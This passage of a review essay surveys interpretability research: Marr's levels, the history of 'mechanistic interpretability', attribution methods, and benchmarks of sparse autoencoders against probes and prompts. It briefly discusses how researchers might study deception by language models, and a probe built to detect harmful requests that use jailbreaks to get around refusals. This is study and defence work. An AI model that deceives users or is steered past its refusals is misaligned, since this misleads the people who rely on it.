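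The modular addition networks suggest that all these placements are too rigid. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm using gradients of the output with respect to the embedded inputs, and many attribution methods rely on the same kind of gradient. When a loan application is refused, such a gradient shows which inputs the score is sensitive to. Zhong and colleagues could use gradients as evidence about the algorithm because they had already worked out what gradients each algorithm would produce.

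Behavioural tests can also address more than one of Marr's levels. Ku and colleagues describe research that forecast language models' mistakes from their training objective, which is to predict the next word. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. This explanation is computational because it is based on what training rewarded. Ku and colleagues also use patterns of errors to infer how models represent several objects at once, which is an algorithmic question.

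Assigning Marr's levels to claims would be more useful than assigning them to methods. He et al. come close to this when they suggest that every study should state the level of its main claim. For a model that matches verbs to their subjects, the claim might be that it writes grammatical sentences, that it finds the subject and then determines whether it is singular or plural, or that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Each claim needs different evidence, whichever tools the researchers use.

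### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on how language models recall facts, which Vilas and colleagues use as their main example, shows what can go wrong when people jump between levels. Vilas and colleagues define the task as completing a triple such as (France, capital, ?). One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word, Paris. They also use a fourth level, between algorithm and implementation, which they trace to a 1976 paper by Marr and Tomaso Poggio and to later work in neuroscience. This level covers basic operations, such as looking up a stored item by a key. The middle layers of a transformer could carry out such an operation.

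Researchers had used causal interventions to locate the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. Hase and colleagues found that this did not tell them where to edit the fact, for instance to make the model name a different capital, although the same layers had seemed the natural place. Someone who judged the locating method by the success of the edits would have concluded that it failed, even though it may have identified the right layers.

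Vilas et al. suspect that the edits did not go as planned because the explanation behind them was incomplete. The researchers knew which parts mattered but had not spelled out what each part did. If they had, the edits might have worked, though that remains a conjecture. He et al. mention that such interventions may also disappoint because networks can partly compensate for a change to one component.

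### Two objections to the levels

Neural networks may not have a clear boundary between algorithm and implementation. Ku and colleagues accept that networks blur this boundary, and He and colleagues think it may be weaker in artificial networks than in brains. Biological neurons are so complicated that many arrangements of them could carry out the same algorithm, whereas an artificial unit only adds weighted inputs and applies a fixed function.

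Modular addition partly supports this objection, since attention strength, a property of the implementation, largely determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. But Nanda and colleagues' formula works on paper without the network's weights, and similar steps appear in networks built from different components. The boundary between algorithm and implementation exists, but people can reasonably draw it in different places. Hamrick and Mohamed, for example, treat a convolutional network, a type suited to images, as part of the implementation when they discuss DQN and as an algorithm when they discuss vision on its own.

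The boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels can also move, depending on how one describes a network. Image classifiers shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant relied more on texture than on shape. He and colleagues note that one can describe such a network as recognising objects by an algorithm that uses texture, or as computing which texture is present. The network does the same job as human vision in a different way under the first description, but a different job under the second.

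A finding at one of Marr's levels can count against a claim at another, so a criticism can't be dismissed just because it comes from a different level. The levels are separate only in the sense that one doesn't determine the others. Accounts at different levels still have to be consistent, and Vilas and colleagues build their method on these "mutual constraints". For example, if both inputs to an adding network have identical gradients, the network isn't using the Clock algorithm. If it fails on pairs it never saw in training, it isn't using the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The test using a cat with elephant skin measured only behaviour, but it ruled out the idea that the classifiers identified objects mainly by their outlines.

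The reply "That is a different level" is therefore good only when both claims can be true together. It works for McCracken and colleagues' single algorithm, since a network can follow their general template and also be a Pizza. But it can't defend the claim that a network is a Clock once someone has measured symmetric gradients in that network.

### Signs of influence on research

There are few signs that Marr's levels have changed how interpretability researchers work. Zhonghao He and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the levels had begun to enter discussions in machine learning but were "far from commonplace". Vilas and colleagues made a similar proposal at about the same time, which suggests that the idea came more from neuroscientists repeatedly introducing it than from its spread within machine learning. The proposals are mostly advice to individual researchers, not conditions in a funding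 call, benchmark or workshop track.

Research may also fit Marr's scheme without having been influenced by it. Computer scientists have long distinguished an algorithm from the program and the machine that run it. Nanda and colleagues published their account of modular addition before any of the proposals described here for sorting interpretability methods by level, and Zhong and colleagues' work followed within months.

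The levels may be more useful for showing what researchers have neglected. He et al. give the example of deception by language models. At the implementation level, researchers would look for the circuits involved. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how a model represents what is true and combines this with an intention to mislead. But first they have to decide what counts as lying for an AI system and under which conditions it happens. He et al. judged that this question, which belongs to the computational level, had received the least attention. A probe that separates honest from deceptive answers is hard to evaluate without a definition of lying, because the labels used to train it already depend on one.

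So far, authors have mainly used Marr's levels to organise overviews. Jumelet introduces interpretability methods by level but arranges the thesis by how each study connects a model's training data with its performance.

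## The label "mechanistic interpretability" and the communities behind it

A few researchers who studied language models were already using the word "mechanism" for the algorithm inside a model, much as Marr might have, before anyone spoke of "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used the full phrase publicly in 2020, in a series of articles about vision networks called the Circuits thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who trace the term's history, report that Olah has since confirmed he coined it to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps.

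This distinction was clear in 2020. Machine learning research was mostly about images, and interpreting an image classifier usually meant making a heat map of the pixels that mattered. Adebayo and colleagues had shown two years earlier that some of these maps hardly depended on the trained model. Olah's team looked at the weights between units instead. They found, for example, that a unit responding to cars gets its input from units responding to wheels and windows. A heat map might show that the wheels in a photograph mattered, but not how the network combined them with the windows.

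Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and switched to language models in 2021. In their first report there, they defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering and compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison caught on, but it leaves open which methods count. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this is partly why people came to use the term for any inspection of a model's internals, since reverse engineering a network requires first looking at its parts.

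### Four meanings applied to two papers

By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a model that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** the work of one community, which formed around the Circuits articles and concern about AI safety.
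- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

In 2017, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues trained probes on the activations of translation networks to find out whether the activations encoded a word's part of speech and grammatical form. They read the activations but did not change them.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for locating a fact in a language model and then editing it. They located facts by activation patching, a causal intervention that copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The procedure has three runs:

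1. In the clean run, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.1.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation. If the probability rises to 0.6, that activation has an effect of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

They repeat the third run for each layer and each word, which gives a map of where the model handles the fact.

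| Meaning | Belinkov's probes | Meng's activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | no, because the probes only read activations | yes |
| Broad technical | yes | yes |
| Narrow cultural | no, because the paper came out before the community formed | unclear, because an influential 2022 guide counted the technique but not Meng's paper |
| Broad cultural | yes | yes |

Some researchers prefer an even narrower technical definition that requires a complete causal chain from the model's input to its output. Meng's experiment would fail this test too, because it shows that an activation matters without showing how later layers use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the requirement would exclude most early mechanistic research, and that few people have adopted it.

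Barez and colleagues used a meaning close to the narrow technical one in their November 2026 survey. An analysis counts as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and makes causal claims, so a probe alone doesn't qualify until someone uses what it found to intervene. This rules out the 2017 probing paper, although Hassan Sajjad, who co-wrote it, is a senior adviser on the survey. But the survey's usage is inconsistent. Elsewhere in it, Barez and colleagues call probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, and their formal definition of the field requires only that internal computations be examined in relation to behaviour.

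Outside the field, the label's broad meaning seems to be normal. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a robotics paper that trains linear probes on the activations of a robot's control model, introduces probing as "a class of mechanistic interpretability techniques". So a reader can't tell from the label whether anyone has tested a causal claim.

### Two communities studying the same models

The cultural meanings exist because two groups studied language models with similar aims. The older group worked in natural language processing. From about 2016 its members published analyses of what neural networks learn about language, and in 2018 they started the BlackboxNLP workshop. In 2020 the field's main conference, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), gave interpretability its own track.

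The newer group began arriving in 2021, when Olah's former colleagues turned to language models. Many of its members came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI might endanger humanity and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Their approach had been new in vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language processing it continued the older community's work, which the newcomers mostly didn't read.

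Part of their evidence is where people published. Until mid-2023, mechanistic research was shared mainly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, along with chat groups and invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI safety community argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The two groups knew little about each other, and the newcomers may have taken language researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

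Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability tend to list language model papers only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Someone who entered the field through these tutorials would miss about five years of earlier work on probes, attention and single neurons.

The newcomers then repeated debates from those years. Around 2018, language researchers found that some probes seemed to extract as much from random representations as from trained ones, or even more. A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may say little about the model. One remedy is to give the probe a control task with the same inputs but arbitrary labels, and to calculate

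selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 4 points, so most of its success could come from its ability to memorise. Language researchers had also learned to check a probe by removing the information it had found and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the same demands for causal checks arose again with the newer community's linear probes and sparse autoencoders. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026) continues the argument, although it does cite the older literature on probes.

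Language researchers had matched single neurons to sentiment or syntax, and critics had objected that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2020, both the Circuits articles and a language processing paper described them, and the newer community later treated them as one of its central problems.

Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that in a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, gave no strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and wrote that it "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He listed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, but listed ROME itself as non-mechanistic.

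Someone could reasonably place ROME outside the field, because half of the paper is about editing facts, which changes a model rather than explaining it. Crediting ROME with activation patching is harder to defend. Two teams had already applied the method to neural networks in 2020, two years earlier, and Belinkov was a member of one of them. Even this well-informed guide traced the method back only to ROME, so its readers were unlikely to find the earlier work.

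Saphra and Wiegreffe support the claim that the newcomers ignored the older literature with examples, tutorials and complaints that researchers posted on social media, and both had published in that literature themselves. They also sort papers into communities mainly by the lead authors' background and networks. This makes sense for a cultural category, but a researcher who cited the older work and went to its conferences would be more likely to be placed in the older community. A better test would count how often papers from the newer community's venues cite BlackboxNLP and check whether this changed after 2023. Still, anyone can check the starting dates of the tutorials and the earlier uses of activation patching, and both support the claim.

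The label may have helped to maintain the split. In vision, it had marked a real difference from saliency maps, and newcomers who applied it to language models could easily assume that "non-mechanistic" research there was also mostly saliency maps. But the label probably didn't cause the split. Language models had suddenly become impressive, which attracted people from many fields at once, and informal publishing alone would have kept many academics from noticing their work.

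### Removing an input, a training example or a component

The same kind of duplication extends beyond language models. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares three literatures on attributing a model's output. Research called explainable AI attributes it to input features, research on training data attributes it to examples, and mechanistic interpretability attributes it to components inside the model.

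A lender who wants to know why a model f gave applicant x a high risk score could use any of the three. The simplest version in each literature is to remove something and measure the change:

- effect of input i = f(x) − f(x without input i),
- effect of training example j = f(x) − g(x), where g is the same kind of model trained without example j,
- effect of component k = f(x) − f(x with component k switched off).

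The lender could remove the applicant's debt from the application, retrain the network without one past borrower's data, or switch off one unit in the network.

All three calculations have the same weakness. When the risk score was the worse of two warning signs, removing either one barely lowered it because the other kept it high. Two similar past borrowers can mask each other in the same way, as can two units that do the same job. Researchers in each literature responded by using Shapley values, for inputs in 2017, for training examples in 2019 and for neurons in 2020.

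Zhang and colleagues list many such counterparts, including these:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace | occlusion | leave-one-out | activation patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | gradient times input | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

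The third row is the most awkward for the original meaning of "mechanistic". Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

effect of activation a ≈ (a in the clean run − a in the corrupted run) × slope of the output with respect to a.

If the corrupted value is zero, this calculation is gradient times input applied to an activation, and it can be just as misleading about large changes. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to get away from gradient-based saliency, but three years later the community using his term had found a good use for the same calculation.

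Similar formulas don't show that anyone wasted effort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that the three literatures benefited from developing separately, because each could compare its methods with the closest alternatives. People who score training examples can compare their scores with other ways of selecting data, and people who score components can compare theirs with methods for pruning a network. The three removals also answer different questions. The lender might learn that debt drove this applicant's score, that a few unusual past borrowers led the model to penalize debt, and that a certain unit carries the information about debt.

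Some researchers also worked in more than one of these literatures. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou invented both Data Shapley and Neuron Shapley, and Andrew Ilyas worked on both datamodels and COAR. In those two rows, the same people carried an idea from one literature to another.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers look for new methods in the empty cells of their full table. For example, no method in the table used second derivatives of the output to score components, though influence functions use them for training examples. But that cell may be empty because a complicated estimate is less useful for components. Influence functions exist because retraining a model without each example would take far too long, whereas switching off a component takes only one more run of the model.

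The separation seems most harmful when someone needs to trace a model's behaviour to both its internals and its training data. By the criteria of Barez and colleagues, attributing outputs to training data isn't mechanistic, because most such methods ignore what happens inside the model. Barez and colleagues include it anyway, since researchers increasingly combine it with analysis of internals. They analyse the internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it. A newcomer who read only work labelled "mechanistic interpretability" would learn only the first of these steps.

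### What the newer community contributed

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the newcomers' reading habits but credit them with making interpretability popular. The newer community brought in many young researchers, some through fellowships, and accounted for much of the field's growth. It also published tools and tutorials that made the field easy to enter.

Its main intellectual contribution was the circuit programme. Language researchers had already described what single attention heads do, for instance that one head usually attends to the previous word. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic explained how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence "A B A B A", a model should predict "B", and it can do so in two steps:

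1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the item that came before it, so each "B" now carries the information "preceded by A".
2. When the model reaches the final "A", a head in a later layer looks for positions that carry "preceded by A". It finds "B" there and raises the score for "B".

The second head is called an induction head. Neither head could do this alone, so a study that classified heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism. Language researchers adopted the circuit approach. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the newer community more often used causal interventions to confirm its interpretations of attention patterns. This community also produced Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, which is still among the most complete explanations of any trained network.

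The older community had studied transformers since 2018 without finding induction heads, though it might have found them on its own given a few more years. Newcomers who compared models to compiled programs may have been more inclined to look for parts that work together.

The two groups have since moved closer. The website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) lists Saphra as a panellist, and BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Many language researchers now call their own work mechanistic, which gave the term its fourth meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the label's appeal to students and funders. Olah coined the term for research on vision models, which has since fallen behind. Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop proposal, describes a gap in the understanding of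 these models.

### Sharkey's two waves

Both communities may also have repeated ideas because they had a common source. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that mechanistic interpretability took its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. Sharkey thinks the field has always had agreed foundations, although people often call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has none yet.

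He compares the two fields' concepts, methods and standards. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that complex representations build on simple ones. They looked for the stimulus that made a neuron respond most strongly, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959, and they heated or cooled parts of the brain to disable them and see what changed. The two fields also accepted similar findings as contributions. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 researchers at OpenAI reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

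Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves, or small paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained anything intelligible, so finding and documenting a unit with a clear meaning counted as progress. Polysemantic units ended this wave by undermining the idea that one unit stands for one thing. Sharkey finds it curious that this caused a crisis, because neuroscientists had known about comparable neurons since perhaps 1998.

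The second wave began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers studied superposition in small networks. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes little interference if few features are active at once. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to recover the directions. The underlying method, sparse coding, also came from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996.

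Sharkey thought that by 2025 the second wave was also in crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of an internal feature. A feature in one autoencoder could split into several in a larger one, so it was doubtful that either had found basic units. Practical results with sparse autoencoders were mixed.

He tentatively suggests a way out that his own team works on, called parameter decomposition. It divides the weights of a network instead of its activations. If θ stands for all the weights, the aim is to write

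θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ,

so that each P carries out one mechanism. The parts have to add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, then removing it should make no difference to a question about mortgages. An internal feature would then be whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey stresses that these are early ideas and not yet a third wave.

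Adam Shai, replying to the post, doubted that parameter decomposition was so different from the second wave. He copied Sharkey's description of it, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and found that the passage still made sense as a description of the second wave. Sharkey agreed that the approach keeps most second-wave ideas, but expected it to clear up confusion about terms such as "feature" and "circuit". When Shai asked what researchers should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none, Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it made a practical difference. Another commenter, TsviBT, objected that people usually use "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that a field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and that they still need a word for this.

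The historical comparison is strongest for specific borrowings such as sparse coding, and weaker for methods such as disabling a part to see what changes, which nearly every experimental science uses. Sharkey's history omits probes, the older language community's main tool, so it covers one community more than the whole field. He admits that the choice of ancestor is subjective. He writes that mechanistic interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, because its researchers have had to fight for acceptance and for an agreed set of facts and practices.

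A crisis is also hard to distinguish from the absence of a paradigm by looking at what researchers do, because in Kuhn's account they argue about fundamentals in both situations. The missing definition of a feature could be an anomaly in a mature paradigm or a sign that the field never had a paradigm. An earlier period of normal science would favour Sharkey's reading. The rush to improve sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024 resembles such a period, though it lasted only about two years and involved mainly the newer community.

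### Philosophical definitions of a mechanism

Kuhn thought that scientists turn to philosophy during a crisis, and in 2025 several people used philosophy to try to settle what "mechanistic" should mean. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. For example, pumping blood is the heart's function, and a description of its mechanism has to explain how the chambers, valves and contractions together move the blood.

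This definition applies regardless of who did the research. Williams and colleagues explicitly extend the label to earlier work in vision and language processing that looked for mechanisms. They also add a condition about audience, because they think the field mainly aims to give researchers and developers a scientific understanding of models. DARPA's programme, by contrast, required explanations for end users.

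Williams and colleagues also reject the common assumption that studying behaviour is inferior to studying mechanisms. Unusual errors can reveal which algorithm a system uses, as with the Pizza networks' trouble with opposite numbers. They reject another common assumption, that each network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and as the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and both descriptions are mechanistic. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model.

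*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, is stricter. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network itself and not a larger system around it. An explanation that quotes the notes of a loan-processing agent would not count.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to useful fictions.
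- It follows the causes step by step from beginning to end, without gaps.
- An experiment could show that it is wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. For example, explaining a Pizza network by the Clock algorithm could get every sum right and still be wrong about how the network adds.

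This second kind of faithfulness is a useful standard, but requiring an explanation to have no gaps is very demanding. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude the work on ROME and induction heads, since neither covers the whole path from input to output. It works better as a goal than as a criterion for what counts as mechanistic interpretability. The first condition is also debatable, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that mechanistic methods could in principle explain whole systems and that researchers concentrated on single models by historical accident. The definition therefore turns that accident into a technical requirement, and it excludes explanations of the agents that people increasingly use.

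The two proposals conflict most directly over whether a trained network has only one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the network contains a unique internal explanation that researchers can extract, though they accept that the best way to present it depends on the reader's purpose and the precision required. Williams and colleagues expect several good explanations at different levels. The dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two fits their view better, because both descriptions made correct predictions about the same networks.

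Neither definition has become standard. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* noted that the mechanistic community still had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

### The label at the 2026 workshop

The community's own workshops have defined the field progressively more loosely. The organisers of the first academic one, held in 2024 at the machine learning conference ICML, defined it as reverse engineering the algorithms that neural networks implement. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), which more than 600 people attended, asked in its call for papers for anything that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it.

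The third workshop was again at ICML, in Seoul on 10 July 2026. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno described the subject as "the study of how neural networks function". These definitions go from the narrow technical meaning to the broad technical one and then to nearly the whole field, since one can study how a network functions without looking inside it.

The workshops' openness probably changed less than their wording. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, which announced the first workshop, already invited work on model internals that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The 2026 description was a single phrase for a general audience, and that year's call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed submissions on all aspects of the field. Unlike DARPA's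 end-user requirement, the label seems to have excluded almost no one. By 2026 it served mainly to bring people together, including those who disagree about whether the field should aim for complete explanations or immediate usefulness.

But a definition that suits a workshop can cause misunderstandings in a review. A reviewer may expect a "mechanistic" paper to include a causal intervention, while its author used the word because the paper examines activations. They could then disagree about the paper's quality without noticing that they define the word differently. The author can prevent this with one sentence, such as "We trained a probe on layer 20 and did not test whether the model uses what the probe found."

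## Sparse autoencoders compared with probes, steering vectors and prompts

Researchers who call their work mechanistic mostly start from a network's parts and hope to work up to its behaviour. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed starting instead with a concept, such as honesty, and looking for it in the activations. The paper called the first approach bottom-up and the second top-down.

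The contrast comes from a 2021 paper by David Barack and John Krakauer on two views of the brain. On the Sherringtonian view, thought results from connections between individual neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which researchers can study without tracing every connection.

Zou and colleagues find a concept by showing a model many statements and asking how much of the concept each one contains. They record the activations, take the differences between random pairs, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. They call this linear artificial tomography, or LAT. The direction can detect the concept in new text or act as a steering vector. They used methods of this kind to raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

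A sparse autoencoder is bottom-up in that it breaks activations down into features without starting from any concept. But each feature is a direction across many units, which fits the Hopfieldian view better than the Sherringtonian one. Since sparse autoencoders and top-down methods both produce directions in the same space, researchers could run the same tests on both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

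A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of a finished model, usually at one layer, and works in two steps:

1. The encoder gives every feature a score, z = σ(W₁x + b₁), where x is the activation vector, W₁ a table of weights and b₁ a list of constants. The function σ turns low scores into zero, so most features are inactive.
2. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results to rebuild the activation, x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

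Training adjusts both steps to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each. Some versions penalise the sum of the scores instead, and others keep only the K highest scores. There are far more features than numbers in x. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, includes some with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

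Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 5), and the decoder has three directions: "house" (1, 0), "money" (0, 1) and "mortgage" (0.6, 0.8). "Mortgage" alone, with a score of 5.8, gives (3.48, 4.64), a squared error of 0.36. "House" and "money" together, with scores of 3 and 5, rebuild the activation exactly. If the loss is the squared error plus λ for each active feature, "mortgage" alone has the lower loss when λ is 1 (1.36 against 2), but the pair has the lower loss when λ is 0.1 (0.2 against 0.46).

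But two different pairs of features give (3, 5). One is three parts "house" and five parts "money", and the other is five parts "mortgage" and one part "money". Both have a loss of 0.2, so the loss can't be used to tell whether the text was about a mortgage or about a house and some money.

The features also come without names. Researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a description. They then check how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. The descriptions are often wrong. One feature that picked out Italian things almost perfectly had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

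### Error at a given sparsity

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers couldn't check a sparse autoencoder's features against one. They could measure the two parts of its loss, reconstruction error and sparsity. Error alone is not informative, because an autoencoder that may use thousands of features at once can copy almost any activation. Researchers therefore compared autoencoders with the same average number of active features (L0) and counted a new design as progress if its error was lower.

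Reconstruction error was a reasonable measure to begin with and easy to optimise, but a low error doesn't mean that the features are the right ones, as the tie between "house" and "mortgage" illustrates. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can account for most of the variation in data without recovering most of the true features.

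Better scores also didn't reliably make the features more useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used features from eight autoencoder designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, to classify text. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Autoencoders with more active features made better classifiers, so the sparsity researchers had worked to achieve was a handicap for this task.

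Scores for feature descriptions can mislead. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in networks with random weights. Average scores can also mislead. In a March 2025 collection of mostly negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme hypothetical autoencoder in which nearly every feature responds to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do almost all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

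### Classifying text with features and with probes

By early 2025, several teams were testing sparse autoencoders on tasks that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing and collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They ran these tasks on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

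An ordinary probe used the model's activations at the last word. A sparse autoencoder probe used only the features whose activity differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128. Both probes used the same labelled examples. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

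Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding a sparse autoencoder probe to five standard methods improved results on unseen test data. For each task, they used whichever available method did best on a validation set. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse autoencoder probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

They had expected sparse autoencoders to do better in harder conditions, where a few meaningful features might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns. So they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the sparse autoencoder didn't help in any of these conditions. It also tended to do worse when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64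 on French texts, where the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders by recording each feature's highest activity anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the sparse autoencoder won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall repeatedly finding a promising result and then a stronger baseline that matched it.

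Smith and colleagues tested a single safety-relevant task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Their test prompts used jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

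The ordinary probe was almost perfect on these new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes on a single feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data well but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the original activations x, its AUC fell by 0.002 on prompts like those in training and by 0.048 on the new ones. This and similar results from other teams led Google DeepMind's interpretability group to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders.

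### Steering on AxBench

Sparse autoencoders were better known for steering than for classification. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot, which then mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this kind of steering works for hundreds of concepts.

They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts for each layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they assembled 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions while working in the concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score was

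3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three was 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge gets nothing if the question was about tax and the answer ignores it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
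| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. The comparison is perhaps unfair, since companies train these models to follow instructions, but anyone who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask. Among the methods that change activations, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented for this benchmark, did best by far.

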